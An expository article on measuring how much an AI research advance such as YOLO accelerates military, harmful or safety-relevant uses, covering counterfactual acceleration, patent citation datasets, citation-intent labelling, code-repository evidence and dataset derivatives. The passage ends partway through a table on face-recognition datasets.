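# Measuring which downstream uses an AI research advance accelerates

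## What it means for an advance to accelerate a use

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) produces methods, datasets and trained models that other people build into later papers, patents, programs and products. Some of these downstream uses are military or harmful, some make AI systems safer, and many fall into neither group. Measuring which uses an advance accelerates means estimating how much sooner each kind of use arrived because of one research result. The tools come from scientometrics, the statistical study of science through its publications and citations, and from the economics of innovation, where researchers have long used patents to follow knowledge from universities into industry.

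Interest in the question comes from the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) take as their model low-emission energy, because the sooner it matures relative to the alternatives, the less the climate is harmed. They propose a similar policy for synthetic biology and AI, in which funders and governments would speed up defensive and safety technologies and sometimes delay those that add risk. Such a policy requires some way to tell which advances accelerate which uses.

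Individual researchers face the same problem. In 2016 Joseph Redmon proposed YOLO (You Only Look Once), a method that finds and labels the objects in an image with a single neural network, fast enough for live video. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of "military applications and privacy concerns," as quoted in Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). He was replying to Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who had asked for an example of a paper that someone should not submit because of its effects on society.

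Other people continued developing the method. *YOLOv4* (2020) appeared about two months later, and its acknowledgements thank Glenn Jocher, who had a public code base for the previous version, for several of its ideas. By 2026 Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), were training a later YOLO model to spot military objects from drones, for both defensive and offensive systems. The same family of models also helps people find landmines from drones, the subject of *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025). These examples show that YOLO has both military and protective uses, but not whether it brought either forward, by how long, or which it brought forward more.

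### The traces an advance leaves

Researchers who build on an earlier paper normally cite it, and databases collect millions of these citations. Programmers import published packages, or copy public code repositories and modify the copies. They also train and test their own systems on datasets that others released. Developers make model derivatives by fine-tuning an earlier model (training it further on new data), merging it with another or compressing it, and they often declare which base model they used.

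A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, usually lasting 20 years from the filing date, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In exchange, the applicant must disclose enough technical detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce the invention. The invention must also be new compared with the "prior art", the existing body of knowledge in its field. This requirement is the main reason patents include references.

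Several people supply those references, for different purposes. *A dataset of scientific citations in U.S. patent Office Actions* (Higham, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) describes the U.S. process. An attorney drafts the text, typically after consulting the inventors, and may cite papers in it as background; these are in-text citations. When filing, the attorney also submits a list of potentially relevant documents the applicant knows of. A patent examiner then searches separately and writes to the applicant to accept or reject particular claims, citing documents as grounds. The references that remain when the office grants the patent form the front-page list.

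That list has a narrow legal function. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat explain in *In-Text Patent Citations* (2019) that everyone involved in an American patent application must disclose the documents they know of that bear on whether the invention deserves a patent, but need not disclose tools that merely helped to build it. Leaving out a relevant document can make the patent unenforceable, while citing too much carries no penalty, so attorneys tend to include more than they need. Examiners add only about 4% of the front-page references to papers and other non-patent documents, compared with about 40% of those to earlier patents. Bryan and colleagues believe that inventors largely write the descriptive text themselves, while Higham and colleagues say that inventors often contribute to it, but not always. On either account, in-text citations are more likely than front-page references to come from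 the people who did the technical work.

One recent project shows most of these traces together. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, work for European defence firms and research institutes, including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. They cite the YOLO papers. They used released versions of the YOLO software, with weights trained on MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images of everyday things. They fine-tuned the models on VisDrone, a public dataset filmed from drones over Chinese cities and suburbs. Then they tested the models on 3,316 frames of their own, showing people, civilian cars, battle tanks and other armoured vehicles.

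### Four claims that are easy to run together

Somebody who finds that project in a database might report that YOLO "enabled" military target recognition. The word covers at least four different claims:

1. Link: some record connects the use to the advance.
2. Reliance: the people who made the use drew on the advance in their work.
3. Acceleration: the use arrived earlier than it would have without the advance.
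4. Differential acceleration: the advance brought this use forward by more than it brought other uses forward.

Citation links between research papers and later patents are common. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Ramberg, 2017) reports that Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones joined nearly 5 million American patents to 32 million journal articles. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cited it directly, a distance of 2 if a patent cited another paper that cited it, and so on. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to some later patent. If chains of any length count, a widely read computer-vision paper is almost certain to link to some military or surveillance patent. Even direct citations take time to appear, with an average of about six years between a paper and the patent application that cited it.

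Reliance is harder to establish, because authors also cite papers to give context, mark a contrast or invoke a famous name. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 specific citations they had made. They said that 54% of the citations had had little or no influence on them. But citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence, so a citation to the original YOLO paper is probably better evidence of reliance than a citation to an obscure one. Reliance can also go unrecorded. An engineer can use a detector every day while developing a camera system and have no legal duty to list the detector's paper on the front page of the patent.

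An advance can be essential to a use and still accelerate it very little. On July 23, 2026, two teams, neither aware of the other, posted proofs of the same result about unclonable encryption, a quantum technique meant to stop an eavesdropper from splitting one secret message into two readable copies. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that the proofs appeared three hours and eighteen minutes apart. Imagine an engineer who builds a product on the earlier paper, by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai. The engineer cites it and could not have designed the product without the proof it contains. Without that paper, though, the engineer would have had a proof of the same result from the other team a little over three hours later.

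An estimate of acceleration means little until the analyst has said exactly what is missing from the imagined world. In this case, both teams had heard about the problem at a talk in the same month, and both credit the same AI model with the central idea. If one of the papers had never been written, the result would have come a few hours later. Nobody knows how long the delay would have been without the AI model, but it could have been far longer.

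In the target-recognition project, the highest scores in every category went to RT-DETR, a detector from a rival family, so by 2026 the defence firms would have had something at least as good without YOLO. YOLO may still have sped up military use. It ran much faster than its competitors when it came out, and RT-DETR, which was designed as an alternative to it, might have come later without YOLO. But the comparison shows that a military project can be linked to YOLO through citations, code and fine-tuned models all at once even if YOLO did not accelerate that project at all.

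Differential acceleration depends largely on what was holding each use back. Liezenga and colleagues found that even the best detector only approached an average precision of 30%, where 100% would mean finding every object with no false alarms. All the models had trouble with small objects seen from the air. The team concluded that training on military images remains crucial, and few such images are public. If that is right, a better general-purpose detector may help people who count cars more than people who look for tanks, because the car counters already have the images they need. A public dataset of armoured vehicles might help the people looking for tanks more, even if it were rarely cited.

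### Acceleration as a difference between two dates

The definitions can now be exact. Let $T_{\text{with}}(u)$ be the date at which use $u$ arrives in the world as it is, and $T_{\text{without}}(u)$ the date at which it would have arrived had nobody made the advance. The acceleration of $u$ is

$$A(u) = T_{\text{without}}(u) - T_{\text{with}}(u).$$

For two uses $u$ and $v$ of the same advance, the differential acceleration is

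$$D(u, v) = A(u) - A(v).$$

Both come out in units of time. If $D$ is positive, the advance favoured $u$; if it is negative, it favoured $v$.

Only $T_{\text{with}}$ can be observed, and even that requires deciding what counts as arrival. The first paper to try YOLO on tanks, the first detector to reach a given accuracy on them, and the first system that an army fields may be years apart. $T_{\text{without}}$ is the arrival date in a counterfactual world without the advance, so it has to be estimated. It can be so far off that "more than ten years" is the most precise estimate anyone can justify. It can also come before $T_{\text{with}}$, which makes the acceleration negative, as would happen if a fashionable method drew people away from a better one.

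Link counts and acceleration can rank advances in opposite orders. Suppose that advances X and Y each have 100 recorded uses. Of X's uses, 40 are military, but without X a rival method would have served the same users two months later. Only 5 of Y's uses are military, but without Y those users would have had no alternative for three years. X looks eight times as military as Y on link counts, but Y brought military use forward by 36 months and X by only two.

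X has many more military uses than Y, which could make up for speeding each one up by only two months. Multiplying uses by months gives a rough comparison. X's 40 military uses at two months each make 80 use-months, and Y's 5 at 36 months each make 180. Link counts therefore still rank the two advances wrongly, though by a smaller margin. They would rank them correctly if Y's military users had had to wait only a year for a substitute, because Y would then have 60 use-months to X's 80.

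Differential acceleration also depends on how long civilian users would have waited. Suppose X's rival would have served civilian users after the same two months, and Y's civilian users could have switched to something else after a year.

| | Advance X | Advance Y |
|---|---|---|
| Military share of recorded uses | 40% | 5% |
| Acceleration of military use | 2 months | 36 months |
| Acceleration of civilian use | 2 months | 12 months |
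| Differential acceleration, military over civilian | 0 months | 24 months |

X has all the military links but favours neither military nor civilian users, while Y favours military users by two years. If Y's civilian users had faced a wait of four years instead of one, Y would have favoured civilian use by a year, with the same 5% in the records and the same 36 months for the military. Even a complete count of links does not include the numbers needed to determine which use an advance favours.

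### Dual use, and advances that are useful for everything

"Dual use" is the usual name for research that can serve both civilian and military or harmful ends, but people draw the boundary very differently. In export control, the term covers civilian goods and knowledge with military applications, and governments restrict who may receive them. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes the complaint that this line can be hard for researchers to see. American biosecurity policy has used a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for work on dangerous pathogens and for knowledge that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat.

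Sam Weiss Evans thinks any such list will miss the cases that matter. Evans's essay *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) opens with researchers at a drug company who had built AI models to steer drug candidates away from toxicity. When they reversed the aim, the system produced 40,000 likely lethal molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. They had not thought of this use until a security conference invited them to speak. Evans concludes that all research is inherently dual use and that oversight should start from that premise.

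Calling every paper dual-use is reasonable as a warning to researchers, but it is useless for measurement because the label doesn't distinguish one paper from another. A comparison of dual-use papers with ordinary ones, such as the study of roughly 600,000 papers that Koo describes in *US tightens dual-use research rules, but study warns of chilling effect* (2026), needs a narrower definition. Differential acceleration avoids part of this problem because it is a matter of degree. Nearly every advance has military uses, but an analyst can still ask whether it accelerated them more than its other uses.

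Many advances in machine learning could well accelerate all uses equally. Suppose a training technique makes every kind of model cheaper to build and brings all uses forward by six months. The acceleration is six months for each use, and the differential acceleration between any two is zero. If a tenth of the people in the field do military work, about a tenth of the technique's recorded uses will be military. Somebody who looks only at those uses will find a long and alarming list, but the list reflects who works in the field, not a greater acceleration of military uses. A technique with zero differential acceleration can still be harmful. When an attack and the defence against it both arrive six months early, the gap between them stays the same, but legislators and everyone else whose work does not run on AI have six months less to prepare.

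*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are so intertwined that holding back one kind would in the long run mean holding back all of them. He thought efforts to keep military science apart from open science succeed only for a while, "lasting perhaps half a decade." This is a strong argument against permanent separation but a much weaker one against measuring differences in timing, because half a decade is itself such a difference, and a very large one in AI.

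### The order of work

Researchers studying an actual advance have to establish the weaker claims before they can show acceleration. They first collect every paper, patent, program and derived model that records a connection to the advance, and check how many of those connections reflect real reliance. They then label the uses as military, harmful, safety-relevant or none of these, as others have done for computer-vision papers and the surveillance patents that cite them. For advance X, these two steps would produce the 40% figure.

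That figure should be compared with a baseline, the military share among comparable advances of the same age and field. If similar methods also stand at 40%, X's share is not unusual. The analyst then considers the counterfactual, and would find that a rival was two months behind X, while the closest work to Y was three years behind. The final step is to decide which research to do, fund or publish, and a funder who had stopped after the labels would reject X and fund Y.

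## Following an advance into patents

To learn how industry used YOLO, an analyst needs a list of the patents that cite it. Compiling that list is laborious because patents cite papers in ordinary text, often with abbreviations or misspellings. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi have compiled patent citations to papers in every field and released them as a free dataset, Reliance on Science, which other researchers now build on.

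### From a line of text to a matched paper

References on a patent's front page are easier to collect than those in the body, because each has its own line, while those in the body sit inside sentences, mixed with commentary. Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, give the example of a paragraph with ten references, four of which use "ibid" instead of repeating details from an earlier reference.

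Their program first searches the text of U.S. patents for numbers between 1800 and 2020, which might be publication years. It finds about 70 million and copies the 500 characters around each one. It discards numbers that are not publication years, such as "1900 angstroms" or the filing date of another patent. It splits passages that contain several references at semicolons and at phrases like "described by", and replaces each "ibid" with the details of the reference before it. To catch references that give no year, it also searches for 40,000 journal names and for capitalized phrases in quotation marks that might be titles. About 40 million candidate references remain.

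The next step is parsing, or working out which words give the author, the title and the journal. GROBID, an open-source machine-learning tool, labels these parts. Marx and Fuegi also wrote rules that skip the labelling and compare the raw passage with known papers. The rules alone produced 23% of the final matches, GROBID alone produced 6%, and both methods found the rest.

The program then matches the candidates to Microsoft Academic Graph, a bibliographic database with 179 million titles. Comparing every candidate with every paper would take quadrillions of operations, so the program first applies a crude filter. The filter keeps a pair if the first author and the year roughly agree and one other detail does too, such as a long word from the title, a page number or the journal. This leaves about 1.7 billion pairs, of which about 1% are correct.

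Finally, the program gives each pair a confidence score of up to 10. Title words in the right order and volume and page numbers in sequence raise the score. A misspelled author or a wrong year lowers it. The program drops pairs that score below 3.

The program also lowers a match's score when the combination of fields is unlikely. It deducts points if fewer than 10% of the surest matches from the patent's broad class go to the paper's field of research, and it deducts more below 5% and 1%. This removes errors, but it also makes the program more likely to discard true links between research and unusual uses, which somebody studying weapons or surveillance may be looking for.

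Machine-learning papers are also harder to trace because they often exist in several versions. The YOLO paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2015 and at a conference in 2016, and a patent may cite either. The program accepts a year that is off by one, so it could match both to the same record, but it would reject a gap of several years. Preprints also lack volume and page numbers, which help raise a match's score. If the database has a separate record for each version, the analyst has to combine them and count each patent only once.

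### How complete the links are

Marx and Fuegi found 16.9 million in-text references in U.S. patents granted from 1836 to 2019. They report that their program found 87.6% of the true links (recall) and that 99.7% of the links it recorded were correct (precision).

Marx and Fuegi estimated precision by checking random samples of the program's output. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires knowing which references the program missed. They hired four research assistants to copy out the references in about 9,000 randomly chosen patents. The assistants found more than 6,200, and the test set consists of the 5,939 that at least two of them found independently. Marx and Fuegi never looked at these references, so they could not tune the program to them.

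The 87.6% recall applies only to the 5,086 references that contained no mistakes. On the full test set, recall was 78.3%. The published version, *Reliance on science by inventors* (Marx and Fuegi, 2022), adds European patents and reports 16.8 million in-text references at 99.4% precision. Its recall is 88% for references without mistakes and 78% for all references. The lower figure is the one to use for real patents, so the data lack about one in five in-text references.

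The dataset has since grown to about 47 million links from 7 million patents, according to *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). About 34 million of the links come from U.S. patents, so a company that patents its surveillance cameras only in China is less likely to appear in the data than one that patents them in the U.S.

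Missing links don't distort a comparison between uses if the program misses the same fraction of each. Suppose that 500 patents refer to an advance in their text and 50 of them are military. If the program finds 78% of each kind, it finds 390 patents, 39 of them military, so the military share is still 10%. If citations in military patents are written more carelessly and the program finds only 60% of those patents, it finds 30 military patents out of 381, and the share falls to just under 8%. Nobody has published recall separately for military and civilian patents.

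A patent's front page and its text contain largely different references. Excluding references added by examiners, Marx and Fuegi found that 46.1% of references to papers appear only on the front page, 42.5% only in the text and 11.4% in both. Bryan and colleagues, who studied 244 leading journals, found that 24% of front-page references also appear in the text and 31% of in-text references also appear on the front page. These figures look much higher than 11.4% mostly because each is a share of one type of reference. As a share of all references, the overlap in their data is about 16%.

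An analyst who relied on front pages would therefore miss more than two-fifths of the links. An earlier study of grants from the U.S. National Institutes of Health relied on them, and Marx and Fuegi calculate that it understated the percentage of grants behind industry patents by a factor of two. University and government inventors put references in the text more often than firms do, so front-page counts could also make an advance look more commercial than it is.

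### Whether a citation shows reliance

A correct link shows only that the patent mentions the paper. Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, tested whether such mentions track the actual use of research. They used a 1994 survey in which managers of industrial laboratories estimated what share of their projects used findings from universities, government laboratories and other public institutions. They collected the patents that each laboratory had applied for in the preceding three years, assigning a patent to a laboratory if the company matched and at least one inventor lived within 35 miles. This gave them 676 laboratories with both survey answers and citations.

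Across industry averages, the correlation between reported use of public research and the share of patents citing it was 0.87. Among laboratories within the same industry, no citation measure had a correlation with reported use above 0.16. Citations can show that biotechnology draws on public science more than car making does, but they are a poor guide to which of two car makers draws on it more.

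Roach and Cohen explain the mismatch with a simple model. The true flow of knowledge into a firm has a part that citations reflect and a part that they do not. Citations in turn reflect the first part, plus the firm's habits in patenting and citing, plus chance. Putting the two together gives

$$\text{citations} = \text{true flow} - \text{uncited knowledge} + \text{citing habits} + \text{noise}.$$

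Uncited knowledge is called an error of omission, and the effect of habits an error of commission. Noise averages out as an analyst collects more patents, but these two errors do not.

Patent citations showed both kinds of error. Laboratories that valued consulting, contract research and joint projects with academics reported using more public research, but their patents did not cite more of it. Citations also missed research that had helped a firm finish an existing project, although they did reflect research that had suggested a new one. Laboratories that were one standard deviation higher in their habit of citing other kinds of documents made 70.5% more references to public papers, but did not differ in their reported use of public research. Laboratories that were one standard deviation higher in their reliance on secrecy made 12.2% fewer references to public papers.

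Roach and Cohen's results suggest that citations alone understate the influence of public research "perhaps by half." They modelled each laboratory's innovative performance using its citations, then added the part of the manager's answer that the citations did not explain. The added part mattered about as much as the citations. Errors of commission, where a patent cites research that did not influence it, made little difference to the estimate. The model was only illustrative, and the patents date from the early 1990s, before deep learning, but the reasons for the omissions still apply.

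Patent citations probably undercount some uses of an advance more than others, which matters more for measuring differential acceleration than the overall size of the undercount. A defence company that gets its computer vision through a university contract, or keeps its designs secret, will leave fewer citations than a company that reads the same papers and patents everything. Citation counts are therefore likely to understate military reliance on the research relative to civilian reliance.

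When Bryan and colleagues went back to the same survey with 6,148 patents from 614 firms, the number of in-text references predicted the managers' answers better than the number of front-page references. They also studied 171 biotechnology patents that each grew out of a published article. The average article had about 30 references, of which 6.9 reappeared in the text of the patent and 4.1 on its front page. More than a quarter of the front pages had none of the article's references, compared with about a tenth of the texts. Even the texts repeated less than a quarter of the articles' references.

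Other tests find that patents often fail to cite research they relied on and often cite research that was not important to the invention. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, summarize surveys of inventors in which 30% to 65% of the patents that had relied on research cited no papers, and 50% to 70% of the papers that patents cited had not been important to the invention. They also collected cases where reliance was close to certain, for example because an inventor had co-written the paper whose idea the patent used. The patent cited the paper in only 26% to 56% of these cases, depending on the kind of case.

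### What examiners and lawyers add

Examiners' references probably explain little of the mismatch between citations and managers' answers. Examiners cite documents that the inventors may never have seen, but they add very few of the front-page references to papers. Roach and Cohen also checked references to earlier patents, where examiners add far more, in a later set of patents from 351 of their laboratories. Removing the examiners' references did not bring the citations any closer to the managers' answers.

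The dataset by Higham and colleagues contains about 265,000 references to scientific literature from examiners' letters to applicants. Each reference is evidence that an examiner thought a paper was relevant to the claims. These references help to show how close an invention is to earlier research, but not whether the inventors relied on it.

Lawyers probably distort the counts more, because they can copy a list of references from one application to the next. Marx and Fuegi found that front-page references reappear in later patents almost 50% more often than in-text ones. Copying may have inflated the counts for some of the most-cited papers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) lists a 1996 paper on tomato genetics that 2,014 patents and 125 other papers had cited by 2013. Probably not all 2,014 groups of inventors found it useful. Rankings by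 number of mentions, such as Nature's *the science papers that patents cite the most* (2026), are easier to interpret alongside a count of the separate organizations citing each paper.

### Why longer chains tell less

Many advances reach patents indirectly. A company might patent a drone that follows vehicles and cite a paper on aerial detection, which in turn cites YOLO. Ahmadpoor and Jones capture such cases by measuring each paper's citation distance from the nearest patent. Ke reports that U.S. patents directly cited 1.41 million of the 32 million papers in Ahmadpoor and Jones's data, or 4.4%. When longer citation chains are included, 80% of papers cited at least once connect to a patent.

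The number of citation chains grows rapidly with each step. If each paper were cited by ten later papers, an advance would reach 10 papers in one step, 1,000 in three and, ignoring overlaps, 100,000 in five. By then the chains from a paper on face recognition and those from a paper on machine translation run through much of the same literature and end at many of the same patents. The military share among those patents therefore approaches the average for the whole field, whichever paper the analyst started from.

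Reliance also weakens with each step in a citation chain. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, authors said that 46% of their citations had influenced them more than a little. If that rate held independently at every step, about 21% of two-step chains and about 10% of three-step chains would have that level of influence at every step. It is safer to count direct citations and report those two steps away separately.

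Counting in-text references shortens the measured distance between some patents and papers, because a patent that seemed to be two citation steps from a paper may cite it directly in its text. When Marx and Fuegi added these references to Ahmadpoor and Jones's data, the distance between patents and research fell considerably.

### How long the links take to appear

Ke followed about 850,000 biomedical papers that U.S. patents had cited. The first patent citation came a median of seven years after the first citation from another paper. For 79% of the papers, patent citations peaked later than paper citations, by a median of six years. Ke dated each patent by when it was issued, so these lags include time spent at the patent office.

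Other studies measure the delay between different points. Ahmadpoor and Jones find an average of about six years from a paper's publication to the patent application. Arts and Melluso find that the median cited paper was nine years old when the inventors filed. Rose and colleagues find a median of eight years from a paper's publication to the patent's, in a sample of European patents that cite at least five papers. Ke's figures are for biomedicine and the others pool all fields, so none gives the delay for machine learning. That delay may well be shorter, given how quickly researchers in the field replace their methods.

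Even a delay of four or five years would matter. At the end of 2026, the patents citing an advance from 2023 are only the fastest ones, and they may not be typical. If civilian users took two years to patent and military users took six, an early count would show almost no military use, and the military share would then rise each year even though nobody's reliance had changed. This is why the advances in the baseline have to be the same age.

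In-text references are available sooner than front-page ones. Patent offices publish many applications before deciding on them, and these include the text but not yet the front-page list. Bryan and colleagues found that every in-text reference in a published application remained in the granted patent, and that only 7% of the in-text references in granted patents were added later.

Most papers never get a patent citation. Ke found that patents cited 4% of biomedical papers, including 14% in biotechnology and 1.7% in general medicine. In the leading journals that Bryan and colleagues studied, the share was 10.1%, and nearly 16% for articles from 2000, which patents had had longer to cite. Neither study gives a figure for machine learning, and a sample of journals would be a poor basis for one because so much of the field's research appears at conferences. A lack of patent citations is therefore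 weak evidence that nobody uses a particular advance.

The number of citations a paper gets from other papers is also a poor guide to how often patents cite it. Of the 1% of papers in Ke's data that patents cite most, only 18% are also in the top 1% by citations from other papers. The paper that other papers cited most, a 1951 method for measuring protein, had 275,527 citations from papers and 247 from patents.

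### Links from similar text

Because so many uses go uncited, some researchers look for links in the wording of patents and papers instead. Rose and colleagues built Pat-SPECTER, a language model that converts a document's title and abstract into a list of numbers called an embedding. Documents on similar subjects get similar embeddings, so a computer can rank millions of papers by their similarity to a given patent. The team started with a model that others had trained on scientific papers and trained it further on patents, using the documents that European examiners had cited as examples of related text.

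Pat-SPECTER was first tested on picking out, from a set of 30 papers, the five that a patent had cited. The highest-ranked cited paper had an average rank of 1.06, where 1 would be perfect. The task was fairly easy because the other 25 papers were chosen at random. GTE-large, a general-purpose text model, did about as well. A harder test used pairs of a patent and a paper about the same invention. Pat-SPECTER ranked the paired paper among the 1,000 most similar in the database for about three-quarters of the patents.

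The figure was much lower for nearly 16 million ordinary citations, where only 13% of the cited papers were among the 1,000 most similar to the patent. One explanation is that many citations are irrelevant, and Rose and colleagues looked for evidence that the legal duty to disclose relevant documents, which American and Israeli applicants have, leads to such citations. Papers cited in U.S. patents were about seven percentage points less likely to be in the top 1,000 than those cited in European patents. But the gap was nearly as large for Canadian patents, and the team does not list Canada among the offices with such a duty, so the duty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

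Text similarity can also miss real reliance. A patent for a security camera may describe lenses, housings and alarms, and mention only in passing the detector that makes the camera useful, so its abstract will not look much like the YOLO paper. A patent for a new detector will resemble dozens of papers on detection, and Arts and Melluso point out that similarity cannot show which of them, if any, the inventors used. Abstracts are also often unavailable. In May 2024, 45.5% of the works in OpenAlex, the catalogue that Rose and colleagues used, had no English abstract. Similarity is best used to find patents for a person to read.

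Arts and Melluso prefer to trace phrases. They took 27 million phrases, such as "generative adversarial network", from scientific papers, identified the first paper to use each one, and searched the full text of U.S. patents for them. Laboratories whose managers reported more use of public research also had more of these phrases in their patents, even when the patents cited no papers. Tracing phrases could work well for an advance with a distinctive name, like YOLO, but is less helpful for an unnamed improvement to a training method. An engineer can also pick up a term from a textbook, so a shared phrase links the patent to an idea and not necessarily to a paper. The patent may even list the method only as one option among several.

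### Uses that never reach a patent

A company can build an advance into its software without patenting anything. In the survey behind Roach and Cohen's study, which covered industrial laboratories of all kinds, about 24% of the labs that used public research had no patents. Developers who release their code openly may have even less reason to file for patents, and their uses leave traces in code repositories instead.

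Some of the most important AI companies patent very little. OpenAI filed 27 U.S. applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed 7, according to Digital Science's patent-data company, IFI CLAIMS, while Nvidia had 128 on AI agents alone. An IFI executive says some AI firms rely more on trade secrets. Someone tracing a new training method through patents would therefore find it at Nvidia long before OpenAI, even if OpenAI used it first.

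Governments also keep some inventions out of the record. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the U.S. patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national security, and it withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts. Researchers can study patents that officials flagged for a security review and then released. But an application still under an order has no public text or references, so an advance that mattered only to such inventions would appear to have no military use.

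## Following an advance through papers, code, datasets and models

Records of use in papers, code and models usually appear much sooner than patents, but only some of them show that somebody ran the software rather than just noticed it.

### Papers that cite an advance without using it

Most papers that cite an AI model do not use it. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models (large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks). They sorted 1.4 million citing passages by whether the model was mentioned as background, used unchanged or trained further. Over the past five years, for every 100 papers that used a model, another 160 only mentioned one, so counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated use by 160%.

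Reading 1.4 million passages by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to label the purpose of each citation. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) uses a common set of labels: background information, use of a method or dataset, and comparison of results. A "use" label is direct evidence of reliance. A "comparison" label is ambiguous because a team that compares its detector with YOLO may have run YOLO or copied a number from another paper. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) uses the labels "supporting", "contrasting" and "mentioning". These are less helpful for tracing use because "supporting" covers both borrowing a method and agreeing with a finding.

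Language models often label citations wrongly. In *Citing Less Critically*, the model's agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) reports that accuracy on ACL-ARC, a standard test set, was 55.7% for citations in introductions and 26.6% for those in conclusions. The models seem to depend on cues such as explicit comparisons and verbs about methods, which are scarcer in conclusions.

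Trišović and colleagues tried several methods, including giving a model the whole paper. The best results came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reading three sentences around each citation. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that it had labelled 2.8% of background mentions as use and 1.8% as further training. Even these small error rates add up, because a paper counts as a user if any one of its passages does. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly counting a paper with $n$ background mentions is

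$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^n,$$

which is about 5% for one mention and 38% for ten.

Trišović and colleagues hand-checked papers with different numbers of mentions, estimated how many false cases the labels included, and subtracted them. Without this correction, the labels would have overstated use by 22% and further training by 124%. The error was larger for further training because it is rare. In 2024, only 0.3% of all papers involved further training, while 3.6% mentioned a model or used one unchanged, so mislabeling even a small share of the larger group adds many false cases to the smaller one. Anyone counting military uses, which are also rare, has the same problem.

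The count also misses some real uses. If a paper cites YOLO in its introduction and then uses it in an experiment without citing it again, the classifier records only a background mention.

### What a code repository proves

The most visible numbers on GitHub, the main site for public code, are stars and forks. A star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone used the code. A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub keeps linked to the original. Some forks grow into new products, but programmers also make them to suggest a correction or keep a backup. A fork with later changes shows that somebody worked on the code, but an unchanged one is little better than a star as evidence of use.

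A declared dependency is stronger evidence. Programmers list the packages their program needs, and an installer fetches them automatically. But the list may be out of date, and if a package contains several versions of YOLO, listing it does not show which one the program uses.

The best evidence in public code that a project uses an advance is an instruction that loads it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for such instructions. They found the names of models on Hugging Face, the main public site for AI models and datasets, in Python files from 194,674 GitHub repositories. Because a name can appear in a comment or a list without the model being loaded, they converted each file into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the program, and checked it for 8,968 known ways of loading a model. About 86% of the repositories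 contained at least one.

Jewitt and colleagues then dropped every repository without a star, which cut the number from 167,959 to 66,819. This filter removes many student exercises, but it would also remove a small contractor's surveillance demo if nobody had starred it. A study of harmful uses should report the count before and after filtering.

Programmers also copy files without making a fork or declaring a dependency. An analyst can find exact copies by computing a hash of each file, a short code that is the same whenever the contents are the same, and looking for matches. Changing a single character changes the hash, so finding edited copies requires a different method. A clone detector splits the code into names, numbers and symbols, replaces the names that programmers chose with placeholders, and searches for long sequences that two files share. Other detectors compare syntax trees.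 Looser matching finds more edited copies, but it also flags more routines that two people wrote independently. A match also doesn't show which programmer copied the other, or whether both copied a third.

Few repositories name the paper behind their code. In *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020), Wattanakriengkrai, Chinthanet and colleagues searched the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors, in each of 4.8 million repositories created between 2014 and 2018. Only 0.4% of all the repositories, and 1.7% of those in Python, appeared to refer to a paper. In a random sample of these apparent matches, 91% really did refer to one. The overall share is low partly because the search covered only READMEs. In a small pilot that covered every file, only 9 of the 72 files with a genuine reference were READMEs. A genuine reference also doesn't always mean that the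 code implements the paper, since the programmer may only be recommending it.

Papers with Code, an index owned by Meta, matched machine-learning papers to code repositories until Meta closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face started a page of trending papers in its place. The old matches are now available only in archived copies, which do not cover newer papers.

### Three datasets that outlived or outgrew their terms

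Datasets are harder to follow than packages because people crop, clean and relabel them, then release the result under a new name. In the most detailed study of this, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan chose three datasets from a list of 54 for face and person recognition. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, was among the most cited. MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus, were the most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn. Both went offline in April 2019, after an investigation raised concerns about how the creators had collected the data and how others were using it.

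The team listed datasets and models derived from each of the three and used a free catalogue called Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited any of them. Peng then read a sample of 946 papers and recorded whether each used the data and under what name.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
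| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 (65%) | 114 (41%) | 152 (38%) |

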